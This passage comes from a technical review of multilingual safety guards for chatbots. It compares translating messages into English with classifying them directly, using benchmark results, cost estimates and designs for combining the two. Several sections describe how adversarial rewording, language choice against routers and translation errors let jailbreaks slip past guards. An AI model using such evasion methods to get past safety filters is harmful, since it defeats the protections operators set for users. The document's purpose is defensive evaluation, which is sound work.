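| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
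| WildGuard | 95.2 | 62.8 | 81.8 | 45.6 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 51.9 | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 36.0 | 45.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 8.7 |

Every guard scored lower on code-switched prompts than on English ones, but at least as high as on prompts in one language at a time. PolyGuard showed a similar pattern, probably because the English words mixed in help the guard. Ordinary code-switching seems less of a problem than a language the guard handles badly.

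The fixed format was much harder. All the prompts are unsafe, so any guard that flags at least one has 100% precision, and its recall is F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 as a fraction. Llama Guard's recall fell from about 63% to under 5%, which supports the view that it mostly missed the unsafe prompts in the X-Guard test. MrGuard still caught about 86% of the prompts without a translator, so direct classification can work on such messages.

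Performance dropped least for MrGuard and GuardReasoner, the two guards that write out their reasoning. The MrGuard paper credits the reasoning, though other differences between the guards may also explain the result. Since the test had no safe prompts, it can't show whether MrGuard also flags harmless mixed-language messages.

### Adversarial queries and unfamiliar rules

A guard can miss a jailbreak because it doesn't recognise the underlying request as harmful. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on requests that broke AI rules from several countries. They first worded each request as a plausible professional enquiry, then made an adversarial version meant to get past a guard. The table gives recall on both versions.

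| Guard | Professional enquiry | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard 7B | 97% | 92% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 72% | 43% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 21% | 8% |
| CultureGuard 8B | 14% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 4% | 3% |

The four lowest-scoring guards missed most of the requests even without manipulation, so their low adversarial scores are weak evidence of its effect. Some rules concern matters such as skipping required human oversight, which a general safety guard may not treat as harmful. Manipulation had a much clearer effect on GPT-OSS-Safeguard, whose recall fell by 29 points.

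BabelGuard, the team's own guard, had an advantage because it trained on queries produced by the same process. PolyGuard had a disadvantage because the team tuned the adversarial versions against a small version of it.

The 7B BabelGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard also received the relevant rule with each query. Without the rule, BabelGuard's recall on adversarial queries was still 90%, but this depended on having seen the rule in training. Zhao and colleagues kept a tenth of the rules out of an early stage of training and tested the guard on adversarial queries about them. It caught only 48% of these queries, or 70% when they supplied the missing rule. The guard's training included adversarial queries about other rules, so it would have done better if it had simply recognised manipulation.

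The adversarial set contained no harmless queries, so it could not measure false alarms. The 7B BabelGuard wrongly flagged 19% of harmless professional enquiries that mentioned forbidden activities. Its lead over PolyGuard disappeared on a separate code-switching test, where both had an F1 of 81.

### When an unfamiliar language looks suspicious

Adding foreign-language jailbreaks to the training data can teach a guard to treat an unfamiliar language or script as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* warned of this in July 2026, and its own early version made the mistake with a Chinese sentence about the weather. Such a guard would score very well on a test made up entirely of non-English jailbreaks, because it would flag nearly everything.

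The remedy is to include every language in both the safe and the unsafe examples. HaloGuard's developers did the same for manipulation in English, putting harmful and harmless requests in the same framings so that the framing alone couldn't reveal the label.

Balancing the languages worked only in part. The table gives results for the larger, four-billion-parameter version.

| Languages | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful share of training examples |
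|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European, Turkish and Hebrew | 12.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 17.6% | 1.9% | 25.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 17.8% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 60.7% | 9.3% | 28.7% |

Elsewhere, the report gives much lower false positive rates for English, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves. Script alone doesn't explain those differences. Chinese and Arabic have false positive rates close to English's, while four of the six Southeast Asian languages use the Latin alphabet.

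The developers partly blame the weaker results in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages on a shortage of harmful examples. Their figures don't support this, because the European, Chinese and Arabic groups had even smaller shares of harmful examples and much better results. The underlying model may be weaker in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, or the translations may be worse. Balancing the labels wouldn't fix either problem.

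Translating first avoids this shortcut, because the English classifier receives no text in the original language or script. But the classifier could learn a similar shortcut if its harmful training examples were machine-translated and its harmless ones were written by English speakers. It might then treat the style of machine-translated text as suspicious.

Each translated example in HaloGuard's training data is in a single language, and the developers acknowledge that the guard only partly covers attacks that mix languages.

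### What search queries can't show

Retrieval experiments can suggest how often translation preserves a request, but they can't fill these gaps. Their test queries come from people who want to be understood, and contain nothing meant to manipulate the system that reads them.

Rare translation errors may also matter more for jailbreaks than average scores suggest. In McCarley's experiments, simple translation errors badly hurt only a few queries, but someone attempting a jailbreak can look for wording that causes such an error and keep using it.

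The guard tests have a milder version of this weakness, because they mostly use fixed prompts. Zhao and colleagues tuned their adversarial queries, but against only one guard. In a fairer comparison, testers would get the same number of attempts against each method and could adapt to its mistakes, and the researchers would count how many harmful requests got through. They would also include harmless messages that look like jailbreaks, to show how many ordinary users each method would block.

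## Do the test sets favour one method?

Many multilingual safety tests consist largely of English prompts machine-translated into other languages. Such tests can favour either method. Translating the prompts back into English nearly restores the originals, so translate-then-classify looks better than it would on messages first written in Hindi or Thai. Guard models that classify directly may also gain if they were trained on machine-translated examples, because the test resembles their training data, but the two advantages may not cancel out.

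### Why a round trip is easier

Every prompt in a translated test was first written in English, so it has an exact English equivalent. It also usually has common words and standard spelling, unlike many real messages, so another translator can easily turn it back into English.

The break-even formula shows that this could change which method does better. Suppose, as before, that an English classifier catches 90% of harmful messages that are still recognisable after translation and 2% of the rest, while a direct classifier catches 70% of all harmful messages. If 95% of the harmful prompts in a translated test set are still recognisable when translated back into English, translating first has a recall of 85.6%, well above the direct classifier's 70%. If only 75% of harmful messages originally written in Hindi are still recognisable after translation, translating first has a recall of 68%, just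 below the direct classifier's.

A weak translator can still fail when test messages translated from English are translated back, as X-Guard's 27-point fall in accuracy showed. But a good result on a translated test is weak evidence of how the same translator would handle messages from real users.

The mMARCO search test had the same flaw, because its "translated" documents were the English originals. Using these originals raised multilingual-E5's Recall@100 from 77.5% to 94.7%. On the Large-Scale test, real machine translation slightly lowered Recall@100.

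### A Polish test in both directions

*PL-Guard* comes closest to measuring this effect in harm detection, because it includes one test set translated from English and another translated into English, both by the same model. The first is the English WildGuard test, which the developers translated into Polish. The second is their own set of 900 prompts and replies, written in Polish by language models and labelled by people. The table gives Llama Guard 3's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

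| Text first written in | Classified in English | Classified in Polish |
|---|---|---|
| English (WildGuard test) | 0.789 | 0.784 |
| Polish (PL-Guard test) | 0.786 | 0.840 |

The guard did almost equally well in both languages on the WildGuard data, which was originally in English, but translating the originally Polish data into English lowered its score by 0.054. Someone who tested only on WildGuard would therefore call the two methods equal, while someone who tested only on the Polish data would prefer direct classification. The two tests cover different content, so scores can be usefully compared only within each row.

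Llama Guard had an advantage on the Polish text because it drafted the labels, which annotators then corrected. Any mistake they missed counts in its favour. But GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which had no part in the labelling, also scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower on the English translations than on the Polish text, with each of three instructions. Nobody checked the translations, and a stronger translator might have reduced the loss. However, real users' slang and misspellings would probably be harder to translate than Polish written by language models.

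The same experiments suggest that training on translated data can help mainly on translated tests. The developers trained HerBERT, a small Polish language model, on three sets of data:

| Training data | Test written in Polish | Test translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Polish examples | 0.927 | 0.678 |
| Polish and translated WildGuard examples | 0.931 | 0.785 |
| The same, plus Polish data from PolyGuard | 0.935 | 0.828 |

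The extra data raised HerBERT's score by 0.150 on the translated test but by only 0.008 on the Polish one. The Polish score had less room to rise. HerBERT may also have learned WildGuard's topics and labelling standards rather than the style of translated Polish, since much of the extra data came from the same English collection as the translated test. Even so, a developer who looked only at the translated test would have greatly overestimated the benefit for text originally written in Polish.

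### What 37 benchmarks contain

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of safety and ten of general ability. They classed eight as wholly native, two as wholly translated and two as wholly synthetic, while the other 25 mix these sources. Seven of the eight native benchmarks test safety, but at least four of those seven consist of hate speech or forum posts rather than requests to a chatbot.

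They also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine qualities. The safety benchmarks averaged 0.44 for covering dialects and code-switching, where 18 of the 27 scored zero, and 0.81 for using local categories of harm.

Only five of the 27 tests systematically measured false positives. In one of them, a code-switching test called CSRT, researchers tried a filter that blocks text a language model predicts poorly, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filter blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones. On a test with only harmful prompts, it might have looked excellent because these errors would not have been counted.

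These scores are approximate. A second rater rescored 12 of the benchmarks and gave exactly the same score 51% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was 0.43 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.21 for the use of native data. Mustafa and Wu then tightened the definitions and revised some of the scores.

They conclude that native-authored benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss. But the two benchmarks they cite for this, LinguaSafe and IndoSafety, are both mixtures according to their own scoring. Still, in IndoSafety's tests, chatbots gave unsafe replies more often to prompts in colloquial Indonesian or a local language than to prompts in formal Indonesian. If translators tend to produce formal text, translated tests would miss this.

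### Tests built from local material

Four recent tests draw on local material, though none consists mainly of messages that people wrote in the language tested.

| Test | Source of the content | How it reaches the tested language | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PL-Guard* | Language models, partly on topics common in Poland | Models write in Polish | People correct Llama Guard's labels |
| *UbuntuGuard* | English queries from experts in six African countries | Google Translate, into ten languages | Models write conversations that obey or break a policy |
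| SalamahBench | Existing safety collections, some by Arabic speakers | Machine translation into standard Arabic, then five dialects | Two models, then people |
| BabelSafe | Rules from 17 laws and policy documents | Models write in each language | Vote among five models |

*UbuntuGuard* is based on queries from 155 experts, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each query into a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote conversations in which a chatbot obeys or breaks those rules. The topics are African, but the text was still first written in English. The table gives F1 out of 100.

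| Guard | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

With the policy in English, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B scored 12 points higher on the English conversations than on the translated ones. The English conversations are the originals, so this gap is closer to what a perfect translator could recover from text that began in English than to the likely gain for an operator translating African-language messages into English.

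The developers also had a model rate the translations, and kept a policy and its conversation only if both scored above 70%. In Igbo, 98 of 388 pairs remained. This filter helps keep the labels accurate, but it also removes the text that is hardest to translate, where translating first would probably do worst.

PolyGuard's steady scores don't show that it handles African languages well, because a guard that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 67 if half of them break their policy.

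*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Arabic speakers had written some of the source prompts in dialect, but the dialect was rarely recorded. The team therefore converted all the prompts to standard Arabic, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate them into the five dialects. In a native-speaker check of 120 Egyptian translations, the average rating was 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for authentic dialect. The other four dialects have not yet had this check.

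The test keeps each request the same while changing the dialect, so it can show whether dialect itself makes a difference. The team used it on chatbots, not on guards that screen prompts. Karnak, an Arabic language model, gave unsafe or borderline replies to 21.5% of prompts in standard Arabic and 25.4% in dialect, averaged across harm categories. For the multilingual model Qwen 3.8 27B, the rate rose from 1.3% in standard Arabic to between 3.4% and 5.9%, depending on the dialect. A third model, ALLaM, showed no clear overall change. Testing only in standard Arabic would have made Karnak and Qwen look safer than they are for people who write in dialect.

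Zhao and colleagues built BabelSafe without any machine translation. Language models extracted rules from documents in their original languages, then wrote 51,000 queries and replies in 13 languages or regional varieties. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 0.85 on PolyGuard's translated prompts, 0.61 on BabelSafe's plain queries and 0.08 on BabelSafe queries reworded as professional enquiries. The PolyGuard classifier scored 0.89, 0.71 and 0.34 on the same three sets.

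The subject matter changed too, from general harms to AI rules, so these falls don't measure the effect of translated tests. BabelSafe's 13 language settings also don't each have their own local rules, because the Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish sections all rely solely on the EU AI Act. The developers told the models to think in the target language instead of translating from English, but that can't guarantee natural Turkish or Korean.

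### When the label or the judge is wrong

A guard can fail a test item because the item is faulty. For example, if a translation error removes a threat but the item is still labelled "harmful", a guard that correctly allows the message loses points. According to Mustafa and Wu, LinguaSafe's translations had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay before a language model and human editors revised them. Revision cut the rates to 12% and 3%.

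People in different countries also disagree about what is harmful. IndoSafety has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. When Abdelnasser and colleagues sorted one of their Arabic collections, they did not count politically sensitive topics as harmful in themselves. Whether a guard should flag a separatist slogan depends on the operator's policy, so testers need to settle the policy before they compare the methods.

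Clear labels can matter more than how much data a language has. In HASOC, a shared hate-speech task, the best system had an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource Indian language, and 0.81 in English. Annotators had also agreed more in Bodo, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.63, against 0.37 in English.

Many developers use models to label test items or judge chatbots' replies, but these models make mistakes too. Abdelnasser and colleagues compared three guards with human labels on 1,440 replies from Arabic language models. The false positive rates here are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

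| Judge | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0% | about 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.4% | about 4% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 6.7% | about 3% |
| Majority of the three | 28.5% | about 3% |

Over 98% of the replies were in standard Arabic, so dialect can't explain the misses. The team deliberately included many replies that at least one guard had flagged, so these rates would differ on ordinary replies. The choice of judge could reverse the ranking of the chatbots. Qwen3Guard rated ALLaM the safest and Karnak the least safe, while PolyGuard rated them the other way round. A majority vote didn't solve the problem, because the two weaker judges outvoted the strongest one.

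BabelSafe's labels also come from a vote among models. Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five models agreed. Human annotators agreed with these labels 88.1% of the time on plain queries and 72.6% on replies, which the developers deliberately made borderline. Agreement varied by only a few points between languages, but all the languages tested are fairly well resourced.

Using a model to judge translations is riskier when it may barely understand the language, as HaloGuard's failed check on Amharic translations showed. The model that rated UbuntuGuard's translations gave an average score of almost zero to those in Tumbuka, a language of south-eastern Africa, and the developers dropped the language. No Tumbuka speaker checked whether the translations were useless or the model couldn't read them.

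### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use messages that people wrote to a chatbot in their own language, including short, misspelt and mixed-language ones. Collecting such messages is expensive but possible. For AraSafe, one of the collections in SalamahBench, 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries wrote about 12,000 prompts. About two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt, so even a collection written originally in Arabic can represent some speakers much better than others.

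Native speakers would label the original messages without seeing any guard's output. The testers would choose the translator and both classifiers using separate development data, and at least one direct classifier would have been trained on translated examples. Before the test, they would fix the thresholds so that both methods flag the same share of harmless messages in each language. If that share is 1% and there are 1,000 harmless development messages, the threshold depends on ten false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The testers should therefore also report the false positive rates measured in the test. A second run with one threshold for all languages would show what happens when an operator lacks the data to set a threshold for each language.

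Testers should report results separately for each language, because an average can hide very poor performance in one of them. On RabakBench, a Singaporean test covered in Mustafa and Wu's review, WildGuard's F1 was 78.9 in Singlish and 2.3 in Tamil. But reporting this way requires a large test set for each language. Suppose the two methods give different verdicts on 20% of harmful messages, and one method's recall is five points higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly 600 harmful messages per language. About a tenth of AraSafe's prompts were harmful, and at that rate testers would have to collect nearly 6,000 prompts in each language.

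A single failure rate also doesn't show why a method failed. To find out, the testers could have people translate a sample of the harmful messages into English, then run the English classifier on both the human and the machine translations. If it catches the human translation but misses the machine translation, the machine translator probably removed what made the message harmful. If it catches both but the direct classifier misses the original, the direct classifier probably handles the language badly. If the harm is missed in both translations and the original, perhaps neither classifier has learned to recognise that kind of harm, in which case a better translator wouldn't help.

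## Does combining the two methods pay for its cost?

Combining the two methods catches more harm only if they tend to miss different messages. In retrieval, they seem to miss different documents, since McCarley's hybrid beat both of its parts and most of the top NeuCLIR systems used original and translated text together. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on messages to a chatbot, so the case for combined guards is based on arithmetic and experiments with other tasks.

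An operator could flag a message if either method flags it, average the two methods' scores, choose one method for each language, or classify directly and translate only when the result is uncertain.

### Flagging a message if either detector does

Suppose translating first has a recall of 0.77, direct classification has a recall of 0.70, and each has a false positive rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, both miss about 7% of harmful messages (0.23 × 0.30), so flagging a message when either method flags it catches about 93%. It also raises the false positive rate to about 4% (1 − 0.98 × 0.98). But if translating first already flags everything that direct classification flags, the operator pays for a second detector and recall stays at 0.77.

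Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The same formula gives the share of harmless messages that both detectors flag, with false positive rates in place of miss rates.

| Correlation of misses | Correlation of false alarms | Combined recall | Combined false positive rate |
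|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 83% | 3.0% |
| Highest possible | 1 | 77% | 2.0% |
| Highest possible | 0 | 77% | 4.0% |

In the last row, the second detector doubles the false alarms and catches no additional harmful messages. Ideally, the detectors would miss different harmful messages but raise the same false alarms.

Some causes of error affect only one method, as when a translator drops an insult or a direct classifier handles Amharic poorly, but others affect both. Two classifiers trained on the same English labels will probably miss the same local harms, and neither can detect a threat that depends on who sent it. Translators and direct classifiers both tend to be weak in low-resource languages, so the two methods could share the most errors where operators most need help.

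Measuring how much the detectors' errors overlap takes fairly little data. Among 300 harmful messages, the two detectors in this example would share about 21 misses if their errors were independent, and 69 if the overlap were complete.

Combining the detectors may not be worthwhile even if their errors are independent. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the combination wrongly flags about 122 more harmless messages for each extra harmful one it catches. That is too many for an operator who considers one missed harmful message as bad as 25 wrongly blocked ones. The operator could instead raise both thresholds until each detector flags 1% of harmless messages. If the recalls fell to 0.70 and 0.62 and the errors were independent, the combination would still catch 89% of harmful messages, with a false positive rate of about 2%. But if the misses overlapped completely and the false alarms didn't,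 it would catch only 70%, less than translation alone caught at the original threshold.

The rule suits guards that miss a lot of harmful content but rarely raise false alarms, which *SingGuard* describes as a common pattern outside English. However, precision can make false alarms look rarer than they are when most of the prompts are harmful. Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 95% on the test where it caught only 29% of harmful prompts. Judging by its accuracy, roughly three-quarters of the prompts in that test were harmful, so its false positive rate was about 4%.

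Other guards block too much, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger found with open models of 17 to 30 billion parameters when requests weren't in English. An operator with such a guard could flag a message only when both detectors do. With the same invented numbers and independent errors, that would cut the false positive rate to 0.04%, but it would also cut recall to 54%.

### Averaging the scores

Averaging the two detectors' scores takes account of how high each score is. Oh, Ko and Yun (2022), in *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks*, tested averaging on ordinary classification tasks. They trained one multilingual model on English examples and machine translations of them. They then ran the model on each test item twice, in the original language and in machine-translated English, and averaged the predicted probabilities. The table gives average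 accuracy in percent.

| Task | Original | Translated | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 55.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| News topics, 1,000 training examples | 76.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| News topics, 10,000 training examples | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Paraphrases | 88.1 | 88.1 | 89.1 |

Averaging beat the better single version by 0.9 to 1.5 points. It did less well where one version was much worse than the other. On Russian news with 1,000 training examples, accuracy was 67.9% on the originals, 61.3% on the translations and 66.1% with averaging.

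In many of the cases that averaging corrected, the model had been wrong about the original but confidently right about the translation, although both had the same meaning. Oh and colleagues attribute this to style, because the model had trained on machine-translated text and so handled such text better. Most multilingual guards also train on translated text, so one guard might gain from scoring both versions of a message without a second classifier. However, any errors in what the guard has learned to classify as harmful would still affect both scores.

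The closest test on toxic text is in *Toxicity Detection for Indic Multilingual Social Media Content* (2022), which describes a combination of models chosen to make different mistakes. Some of the models were trained on comments in both their original and transliterated forms, but the test involved no translation.

### Giving the classifier several translations

Probabilistic structured queries keep several translations of each word, and a classifier can similarly read several translations of a whole message. Ponti, Kreutzer and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Latent Translations for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, took the 12 likeliest translations of each text from Marian, an open translation system. They ran an English classifier on each and averaged the results:

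P(label | message) ≈ (1/*k*) Σ P(label | translation *i*), with *k* = 12

The table compares this with using a single translation from Marian or Google. It gives average accuracy in percent. On the first two tasks, Google's average covers a few more languages.

| Task | Marian, one | Marian, twelve | Google, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 76.9 | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| Logical inference | 78.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
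| Paraphrases | 83.7 | 84.3 | 87.2 |

Using twelve translations helped on every task, but using one translation from a better system helped more. The gains on the first two tasks tended to be larger where translation was poor. On the reasoning task, accuracy in Haitian Creole rose from 56.0% to 61.6%. But accuracy in Urdu barely changed on the inference task, perhaps because Marian's Urdu translations were too poor for any of them to help.

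One example shows how the extra translations help. A Turkish item says that a man drank too much at a party and asks what happened next. Turkish pronouns don't show gender, and the most likely translation of the right answer was "She had a headache the next day", so the classifier chose the wrong answer. The next two translations used "he", and the classifier chose the right answer with both.

Weighting each translation by its probability made the results worse, whereas probabilistic structured queries depend on such weights. Ponti and colleagues found that a translation's rank was a poor predictor of how useful it was to the classifier.

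When a guard averages its scores across several translations, the benefit depends on how many of them preserve the harmful meaning. Suppose the Spanish message about the colleague whom nobody can stand scores 0.8 when translated correctly and 0.3 when translated as "nobody supports her". If two of three translations are correct, the mean is 0.63 and a threshold of 0.5 catches the message. If only one is correct, the mean is 0.47 and the guard misses it. Using the highest score would catch the message in both cases, but it would also give every harmless message several chances to trigger a false alarm. With 12 translations and a 2% chance each, the false alarm rate could reach 22% if the errors were independent. It would probably be far lower in practice, because most of the translations would be nearly identical. That similarity also limits the benefit, since a translator that gets a slang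 word wrong once will probably get it wrong every time.

### Choosing a method for each language

Routing by language runs only one detector on each message. In Upadhayay and Behzadan's comparison of X-Guard and Llama Guard 3 8B, a router that used X-Guard for German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and Llama Guard for French, Italian and Spanish, would have averaged 82.6% accuracy, about three points more than Llama Guard alone. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the router's choices are based on the same test results used to score it, and X-Guard's 1.4-point lead in Portuguese could be chance.

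An operator with no test results for a language might use the amount of text available in it as a guide. The pattern reported in *Translate, then Detect* would favour translating well-resourced languages, but current guards that classify the original text directly also do best in those languages.

The right choice also depends on the classifier. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) reports that English translations helped most of the language models tested, but Command R+, which was trained on more languages, did better with the original text. An operator who replaces the classifier should therefore retest the routing.

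The better method also depends on the task. Artetxe and colleagues found that translation suits commonsense reasoning, while multilingual models do better on sentiment analysis. By analogy, translation might suit veiled requests and direct classification might suit insults, but it is hard to route messages this way without classifying them first.

Another option is to estimate the quality of each translation and use the direct score when the estimate is low. This saves no computation, because the system has to translate the message first. A fluent, mostly accurate translation can also get a high rating even if it has lost the one word that made the message a threat.

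A router can also take cost into account. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) describes a system that sends prompts in ten languages to whichever model *m* has the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. Suppose direct classification has an 80% chance of a correct verdict and costs 1 unit, while translating first has an 88% chance and costs 4. At λ = 0.01, translation wins by 0.84 to 0.79. At λ = 0.05, direct classification wins by 0.75 to 0.68. For guards, a missed threat should also count for more than a false alarm, which a single chance of success doesn't reflect.

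With routing, someone attempting a jailbreak can choose a language that the router sends to a weak detector, and then has to get past only that one. Under the "either flags" rule, they would have to get past both. The router may also send mixed-language messages to the wrong detector.

### Translating only uncertain messages

Selective translation can keep much of the benefit of translating everything, with far less translation. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes a method that detects when a model has misunderstood a question and adds an English translation only then. It translated about 20% of questions on average. Average accuracy on maths problems rose from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% when every question was translated. On a broader knowledge test, it rose from 72.7% to 74.3%, compared with 76.5% with full translation. However,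 the detector examined up to thousands of tokens of the model's reasoning, and many guards write only a label, which would give it no written reasoning to examine.

Selecting by confidence is simpler but can miss much of the benefit. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) added English when a model's confidence was low or when its better-calibrated middle layers gave a different answer with high confidence. On reading-comprehension questions in Urdu and Yoruba, this raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy from 46% to 71%, but using English for every question gave 85%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55%, compared with about 44% using either language alone. The English text came from the benchmark, so the experiment included no translation errors, and Mitra and Agrawal didn't count the cost or delay of translating.

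A guard can also give a wrong score with high confidence. If it doesn't recognize a slang term for a drug, it may score a request for that drug 0.02, and the message will never reach the translator.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design, in which a small guard passes hard cases to a larger one, on English safety data. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.67, and the eight-billion version had 0.71. A perfect router would have reached 0.81 while using the large guard on only 5% of the messages, because the two guards often made different mistakes.

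Real routers did much worse. A router has to find the messages that the small guard gets wrong and the large one gets right. Choosing the messages on which the small guard was uncertain, with scores between roughly 0.11 and 0.89, gave an average F1 of 0.35. Calibrating the scores first lowered the F1, to 0.17 with one common method. Lee and colleagues explain that a guard's uncertainty shows where it may be wrong but not whether the other guard would be right. The router they trained on the small guard's internal values, using examples labelled with both guards' results, had an F1 of 0.50.

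A translation router would need similar training, using messages in many languages and both methods' verdicts on them. Otherwise, it might mostly translate messages that are just as ambiguous in English.

### What translation costs to run

A direct guard can score a message after reading it once, but a translator has to write out every word. The next table uses invented figures. Direct classification and English classification each take 1 unit of computing and 50 milliseconds, while translation takes 3 units and 400 milliseconds.

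| Design | Average computing | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 1.0 | 50 ms |
| Translate every message | 4.0 | 450 ms |
| Run both at once | 5.0 | 450 ms |
| Translate 30% of messages, chosen by language | 1.9 | 170 ms |
| Classify directly, then translate the uncertain 20% | 1.8 | 140 ms |

The averages do not show how unevenly routing by language affects users. Each check takes 450 milliseconds for speakers of the languages that the system translates and 50 milliseconds for everyone else. The operator can hide some of the delay by letting the chatbot start generating its reply during the check and withholding the text until the guard has finished.

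The translator also needs maintenance, because slang changes and vendors update commercial translation systems, sometimes without much notice. An update can shift the English classifier's scores, so the operator has to recheck the thresholds in every language. Running both methods means maintaining two detectors and a rule for combining them.

Sending messages to an outside translation service also creates a privacy risk, since people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal problems. An operator can avoid this by running a translator on its own servers, but that takes more computing and may produce worse translations. Translating only messages with uncertain classifications sends fewer to the outside service, but those may be among the most sensitive.

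An English translation helps reviewers who don't speak the user's language, but a reviewer who reads only a bad translation will repeat the classifier's mistake. The operator can get this help without translating every message. If a direct guard flags 2% of messages, the system can translate only those, after the guard has acted. Reviewers would then see none of the harm that the guard missed unless the operator also translated a random sample of the rest.

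### Why a chatbot filter can't translate in advance

A search engine can translate its documents before anyone searches them and reuse the translations for years, so translation adds little computation per search and the searcher never waits for it. A guard can't translate a chatbot message until the user sends it, and it usually needs the translation only once. Storing translations helps only with repeated text, such as jailbreak prompts that people copy from the internet.

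Translate-train is the closest equivalent to translating documents in advance, because the developer does the translation before the guard goes into service. A service that translated ten million messages a day would translate nearly seven times as much every day as PolyGuard's developers did for their whole training set.

### Checking replies as the chatbot writes them

Chatbots usually show a reply while they are still writing it, so a guard that waits for the full reply may act after the user has read the harmful part. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by scoring every token as the chatbot produces it. To reduce false alarms, it flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row.

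Qwen3Guard's developers needed training data that marked where each reply became harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they cut each reply off after every token and had several models continue it. A token counted as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token to be unsafe.

People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Streaming lowers F1 by around two points on average, but small models can lose more outside English. On PolyGuard's test of replies, the smallest streaming model scored about the same as its non-streaming counterpart in English (76.1 against 75.7) and four points lower in the eight languages that the report groups as "others" (68.8 against 72.8).

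An ordinary guard can imitate streaming by rereading the reply from the start every 32 tokens, but the work grows quickly as the reply gets longer. For a 640-token reply, it would read 6,720 tokens in total, while the streaming guard reads each token once. Saving earlier computations would narrow the gap.

Translation is hard to combine with streaming because the system would have to hold back each sentence until it had translated and checked it. In Japanese, for example, the verb usually comes last and carries the negation, so it may be unclear whether the chatbot is recommending a dose or warning against it until the sentence ends. The Qwen team tested streaming detection in a system that used a 40-token buffer, deleted unsafe text and had the chatbot try again. A buffer of that size might leave room to translate a short sentence, but nobody appears to have tested this with a guard that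 translates.

An operator could use direct detection while the chatbot writes, then translate the finished reply and check it again. If the second check finds harmful content, the operator could remove the reply or end the conversation, though the user might already have read or copied the text.
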